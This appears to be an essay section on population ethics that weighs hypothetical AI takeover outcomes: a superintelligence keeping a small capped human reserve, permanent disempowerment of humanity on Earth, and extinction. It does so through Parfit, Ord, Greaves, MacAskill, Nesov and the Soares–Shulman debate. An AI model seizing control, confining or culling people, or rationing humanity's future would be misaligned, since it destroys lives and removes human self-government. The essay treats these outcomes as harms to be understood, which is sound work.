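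Being left alone could also go badly. Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI might grant every human wish without safeguards, and humanity would end the first time somebody wished for that. Or it might put everyone into a simulation and ignore them, and the first people to master the simulated world could become its permanent dictators.

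A reserve of 5,000 people would mean a severe loss of cultural variety. The world has roughly 7,000 living languages, so the reserve could not hold even one person from each language community. Records could preserve the languages' grammar and songs, but hardly anyone would be left to use them.

During the Cold War, people debated a similar choice, whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan (1986) objects that no actual policy offered a stark choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war, but accepts that comparing the two has some point. One argument for preferring domination was that empires fall, and the Soviet Union did collapse a few years after McMahan wrote. People ruled by a superintelligence might have no hope that its rule would end.

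### Why a permanent limit matters more than a small number

A population that grows by a fraction *g* each year takes

ln(*N*/*N*₀)/ln(1 + *g*)

years to grow from *N*₀ to *N*. Going from 5,000 people to eight billion means multiplying by 1.6 million. At 1% a year this takes about 1,440 years, at 2% about 720, and at 0.1% about 14,300. People would have to want large families, and in many rich countries today they have too few children to replace themselves. But if free people chose to stay few, that would at least be their own decision.

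With a permanent cap, the population would still be 5,000 after 1,440 years and after a million. Parfit wrote that the Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years. The table gives the total years of human life over that period, assuming the free population stops growing at eight billion.

| Population | Size after 1,440 years | Years of life in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 with a permanent cap | 5,000 | 5 trillion |
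| 5,000 free to grow at 1% a year | 8 billion | 8 billion billion, less 11 trillion |
| 8 billion throughout | 8 billion | 8 billion billion |

Starting again from 5,000 people would lose about one part in 750,000 of the total, while the cap would leave only one part in 1.6 million.

This is why Parfit thought the last few survivors of a disaster matter so much. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the biggest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and if its possible history were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed. Survivors of the smaller war could still continue that history.

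An AI that kept 5,000 people would have let 99.99994% of humanity die. If it then left the survivors free and gave them room, the outcome would be like Parfit's war with survivors. If it permanently capped their number, the outcome would look the same at first but would be much closer to Parfit's war that kills everyone.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. One is classical utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of happiness and would mourn all the happy lives that extinction prevents. If people in the reserve were as happy as anyone else, it would contain one part in 1.6 million of that happiness. Even so, a reserve that lasted a billion years would contain about 16 times as many years of life as the people now alive have left, which is 320 billion if they average 40 years each. A utilitarian might therefore prefer the reserve to a future in which everyone now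 alive lives out their life in peace but nobody has children, which most people would probably find hard to accept.

Parfit's other group cares about what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called ideal goods, meaning the sciences, the arts and progress towards a wholly just world community. Its members think the highest achievements matter most and lie in future centuries. A small population would produce them slowly. If one person in ten million is capable of the greatest work in some field, the reserve would have such a person about once every 160,000 years, while eight billion people would have ten a year. An AI could improve the odds with good teaching. But a wholly just community seems out of reach for people who have no say in how the world is run, whatever their number.

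### Survival with lost potential

Nick Bostrom's widely used 2013 definition of existential risk covers not only extinction but also the "permanent and drastic destruction" of Earth-originating intelligent life's "potential for desirable future development". A permanent reserve easily fits this definition. Eight billion people on Earth under AI rule probably fit it too, since they would lose everything beyond one planet. However, the AI would itself be intelligent life from Earth, so if it built a wonderful civilisation of its own, the definition might not count even human extinction as an existential catastrophe.

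*Existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to using one name for both extinction risks and what it calls stagnation risks, in which humanity survives but never fulfils its potential. Most ethical views make preventing extinction a priority, but fewer give the same priority to preventing stagnation. Someone who hears "existential risk" may agree that it is terrible while thinking only of extinction.

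*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia with civilisation intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the examples of survivors who can never again be more than foragers and of "a world in chains", where a global totalitarian regime has enslaved everyone. A harsh reserve would resemble the world in chains. A comfortable one is harder to classify, because the people in it might have lives of real value but no future beyond it.

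Ord also classifies dystopias by who wants them, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on dystopia. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most of the inhabitants want a desired one. A reserve full of people who longed to leave would be an enforced dystopia, with the AI as the enforcer. If the AI altered them until they were content, as it might if contented people were more useful, the reserve would become a desired dystopia.

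Under some theories, even a very good world can count as a dystopia. The same page describes a world in which everyone permanently enjoys the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian could call this a dystopia because a world designed for the best possible experiences would contain so much more happiness. Earth under a kind AI would be in the same category, although most people alive today would be better off there than they are now.

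In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks whether existential catastrophe should be defined as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the AI keeps a remnant of 5,000 people, and there is a one in a million chance that it eventually frees them and gives them a galaxy. The best future open to them is still extremely good, so in one sense their potential remains, but the expected value of their future has fallen almost to nothing. Expected value seems the better guide here, because a possibility that people can do nothing to bring about is worth little to them.

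### Harm to actual people

Many people hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. On this view, a takeover is bad because it harms actual people, not because it prevents others from being born. A reserve of 5,000 people is then hardly better than extinction, since the other 7,999,995,000 still die. AI rule over Earth might do much less harm, and people whom the AI cured of a disease could be better off overall.

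Person-affecting views have difficulty with choices that affect who will exist in later generations. In his essay on *The Further Future*, Parfit imagines a community that chooses the riskier of two energy policies. People live slightly better for two centuries, and then a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. But the choice of policy also changes who has children with whom, and when, so after two centuries the victims are people who would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for them. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem.

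A takeover would have an even greater effect on which people are born later. A girl born in the reserve two hundred years after it would not have existed without it, so she could not complain that it had made her worse off. Parfit was sure there was some objection to the risky policy, but admitted that he had not found the principle that would explain the objection.

The problem is less serious for confinement than for the takeover itself. Once the girl exists, the AI could let her out, and she might be much better off if it did. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can therefore condemn the AI for keeping her in. They would find it harder to condemn the cap on births, because people who are never born can't suffer from it.

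Some principles would favour the reserve. Maximin, for example, ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off group is. If the AI kept its 5,000 people in comfort, the worst-off person alive would be far better off than the worst-off person is today. Parfit rejects maximin for choices of this kind. He imagines that every nation except France ceases to exist, and that the French become much worse off than before but are still better off than the poorest nation would have been. Maximin implies that this is an improvement, which Parfit calls absurd, and the reserve is a more extreme version of the same case.

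### When a remnant could be worse than none

Suffering-focused views give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. The strictest ones hold that no amount of happiness can make up for intense suffering. On these views, a reserve where people suffer could be worse than extinction, because an empty world has no suffering. The reserve would become worse the longer it lasted, and keeping eight billion people in the same condition would be worse than keeping only the reserve.

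A takeover that killed everyone would still be bad, because billions of frightened people might die painfully. But keeping only a small reserve of humans would involve nearly all of the same deaths. Stored records of people also carry a risk, because whoever holds them could run them under any conditions.

A moderate version of the view is easier to apply. In *Better Futures*, an essay series published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) estimates that, allowing for uncertainty about which moral theory is right, bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. At a weight of ten, a life adds value only if it contains more than ten hours of happiness for every hour of equally intense suffering. People in a dull but painless reserve could meet that standard, but people who lived like battery hens would not.

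Parfit gives a reason to doubt the stricter versions. He imagines a population much larger than today's, in which everyone is far better off than people now but each life includes some intense suffering. If the extra suffering counts and the extra happiness does not, this world is worse than ours once it is large enough, which Parfit considers ridiculous. He agrees that suffering is bad, but denies that it would be better for people with good lives never to have existed.

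### Where the views agree

| View | 5,000 in a reserve | 8 billion on Earth under AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarian | Recovers almost none of what extinction loses | Far better than the reserve, but a tiny part of what was possible |
| Ideal goods | Very slow progress | Faster progress, but no self-government |
| Lost potential | An existential catastrophe | Probably one too |
| Person-affecting | Nearly as bad as extinction | Perhaps little harm |
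| Suffering-focused | Worse than extinction if lives are bad enough | The same, on a larger scale |

A permanent reserve would not be a good substitute for the world as it is under any of these five views. The main problem is the deaths on a person-affecting view and the lost future on a utilitarian one. Someone who focuses on suffering might consider even a pleasant reserve no better than extinction. The quality of life inside the reserve matters on all five views, though to different degrees.

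The reserve looks much better to someone who values the survival of the human species for its own sake. People value sloths this way when they are content to have a few thousand of them, but few would think it an adequate way to value their own families.

The views differ far more about Earth under AI rule. If life there was good, there might be little to regret on a person-affecting view, but many people who care about humanity's potential would consider the outcome one of the worst disasters possible.

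### Permanent disempowerment

Nesov's essay is about a future of this second kind. In permanent disempowerment, humanity survives but never regains control of more than a tiny share of the available resources. Its members don't have to stay on Earth or keep human bodies, since Nesov counts all the minds that develop from today's civilisation as part of humanity's future.

Nesov expects AIs that care slightly about people to give them good lives, so he regards the limit on humanity's resources as the one serious loss. Within that limit, a superintelligence could make the best use of humanity's share that physics allows. It could even leave people with problems to solve, if solving them was part of a good life.

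The limit would eventually affect individuals too. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so a person who wanted to grow into a mind as powerful as the leading AIs would have to stop far short of it. After the stars burn out, energy will become scarce, and a civilisation with a tiny share, along with the people in it, would have to shrink or end sooner than one with a galaxy.

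One commenter thinks Nesov's outcome would be fragile because it requires people's value to the AIs to fall within a narrow range. If people were slightly less valuable to the AIs than other uses of the same resources, they would die out, and if they were slightly more valuable, the AIs would give them a real share of power.

Nesov also argues that humanity need not hurry into this bargain, because it could wait a thousand years to build a superintelligence and still claim far more than the small share it might get from AIs within ten. Ord calculates in *The precipice* that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, so a thousand-year wait would lose one part in five million. The people now alive would lose much more, because without better medicine they would all die during the wait. Whether someone would risk permanent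 disempowerment for a chance at a very long life may therefore depend on whether they put present lives or the long future first.

### What most people care about

Nate Soares and Carl Shulman disagreed about these priorities in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares did not rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. But he had not considered much which was more likely, because he thought the difference hardly mattered compared with the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation from Earth could reach. In the supplement to their book, he and Yudkowsky call it a "cosmic-scale tragedy" for humanity to end up in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars with life.

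Shulman replied that most people care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment. So he thought it was important to get the facts about survival right. If people would probably live, telling them they would almost certainly die could frighten them into supporting a cause whose reasons they did not share. He compared this to climate activists falsely saying that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone.

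Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, since he did expect people to die. He also doubted Shulman's account of what people want. Many people say they mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones, but Soares guessed that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken. Paul Christiano agreed with Shulman about the chances of survival, but he still cared a lot about whether humanity built a flourishing civilisation, not only about whether people died.

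*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) provides some experimental evidence for each side. It tested Parfit's guess about public opinion on 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought humanity should prevent its extinction, but they did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone but from which humanity recovers. They seemed to be thinking mostly about the immediate deaths, as Shulman would expect. But more of them found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, or told them that the survivors would build a utopia.

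This gives Soares some support, since a little prompting changed people's answers. But prompting is different from long reflection, and the study compared extinction with a catastrophe that allowed recovery, rather than with a comfortable life on Earth that had no prospect of anything more. Asking people to rank descriptions of all four outcomes would be a better test.

The value of a sliver also depends on how value grows with size. Suppose, very crudely, that each of the roughly 400 billion billion stars within reach could support eight billion people. If value is proportional to population, eight billion people confined to Earth have one part in 400 billion billion of what was possible, and Soares is right that nearly everything is lost. If value grows with the logarithm of population, they have about 32% of the possible value, and a reserve of 5,000 people has about 12%. Few people would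 use either formula exactly. But anyone who thinks the billionth galaxy matters less than the first should consider being confined to Earth under AI rule a smaller loss than Soares does.

MacAskill agrees with Shulman that most people care much more about near-term catastrophe than about how well the distant future goes. He concludes from this that too few people are working on the distant future. Let *S* be the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and let *F* be the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best that humanity could realistically achieve. The expected value is *SF*. Making it certain that humanity avoids the loss would add *F*(1 − *S*), and making the future as good as it realistically could be would add *S*(1 − *F*). MacAskill's own views are close to *S* = 80% and *F* = 10%. With those numbers, the first gain is 2% and the second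 is 72%, which is 36 times as large.

MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment, like extinction, as a failure to survive, so in this calculation all four outcomes are worth roughly nothing. That is a harsh judgement on eight billion people leading good lives, and it follows from comparing their world with the best feasible future. By the same standard, a humanity that kept control would get only 10% of what was possible. Losing control would then take away that 10%, whereas Soares's wording suggests it would take away the whole cosmic endowment. But free people could still learn to do better than 10%, while people under permanent AI rule could improve only as far as the AI let them.
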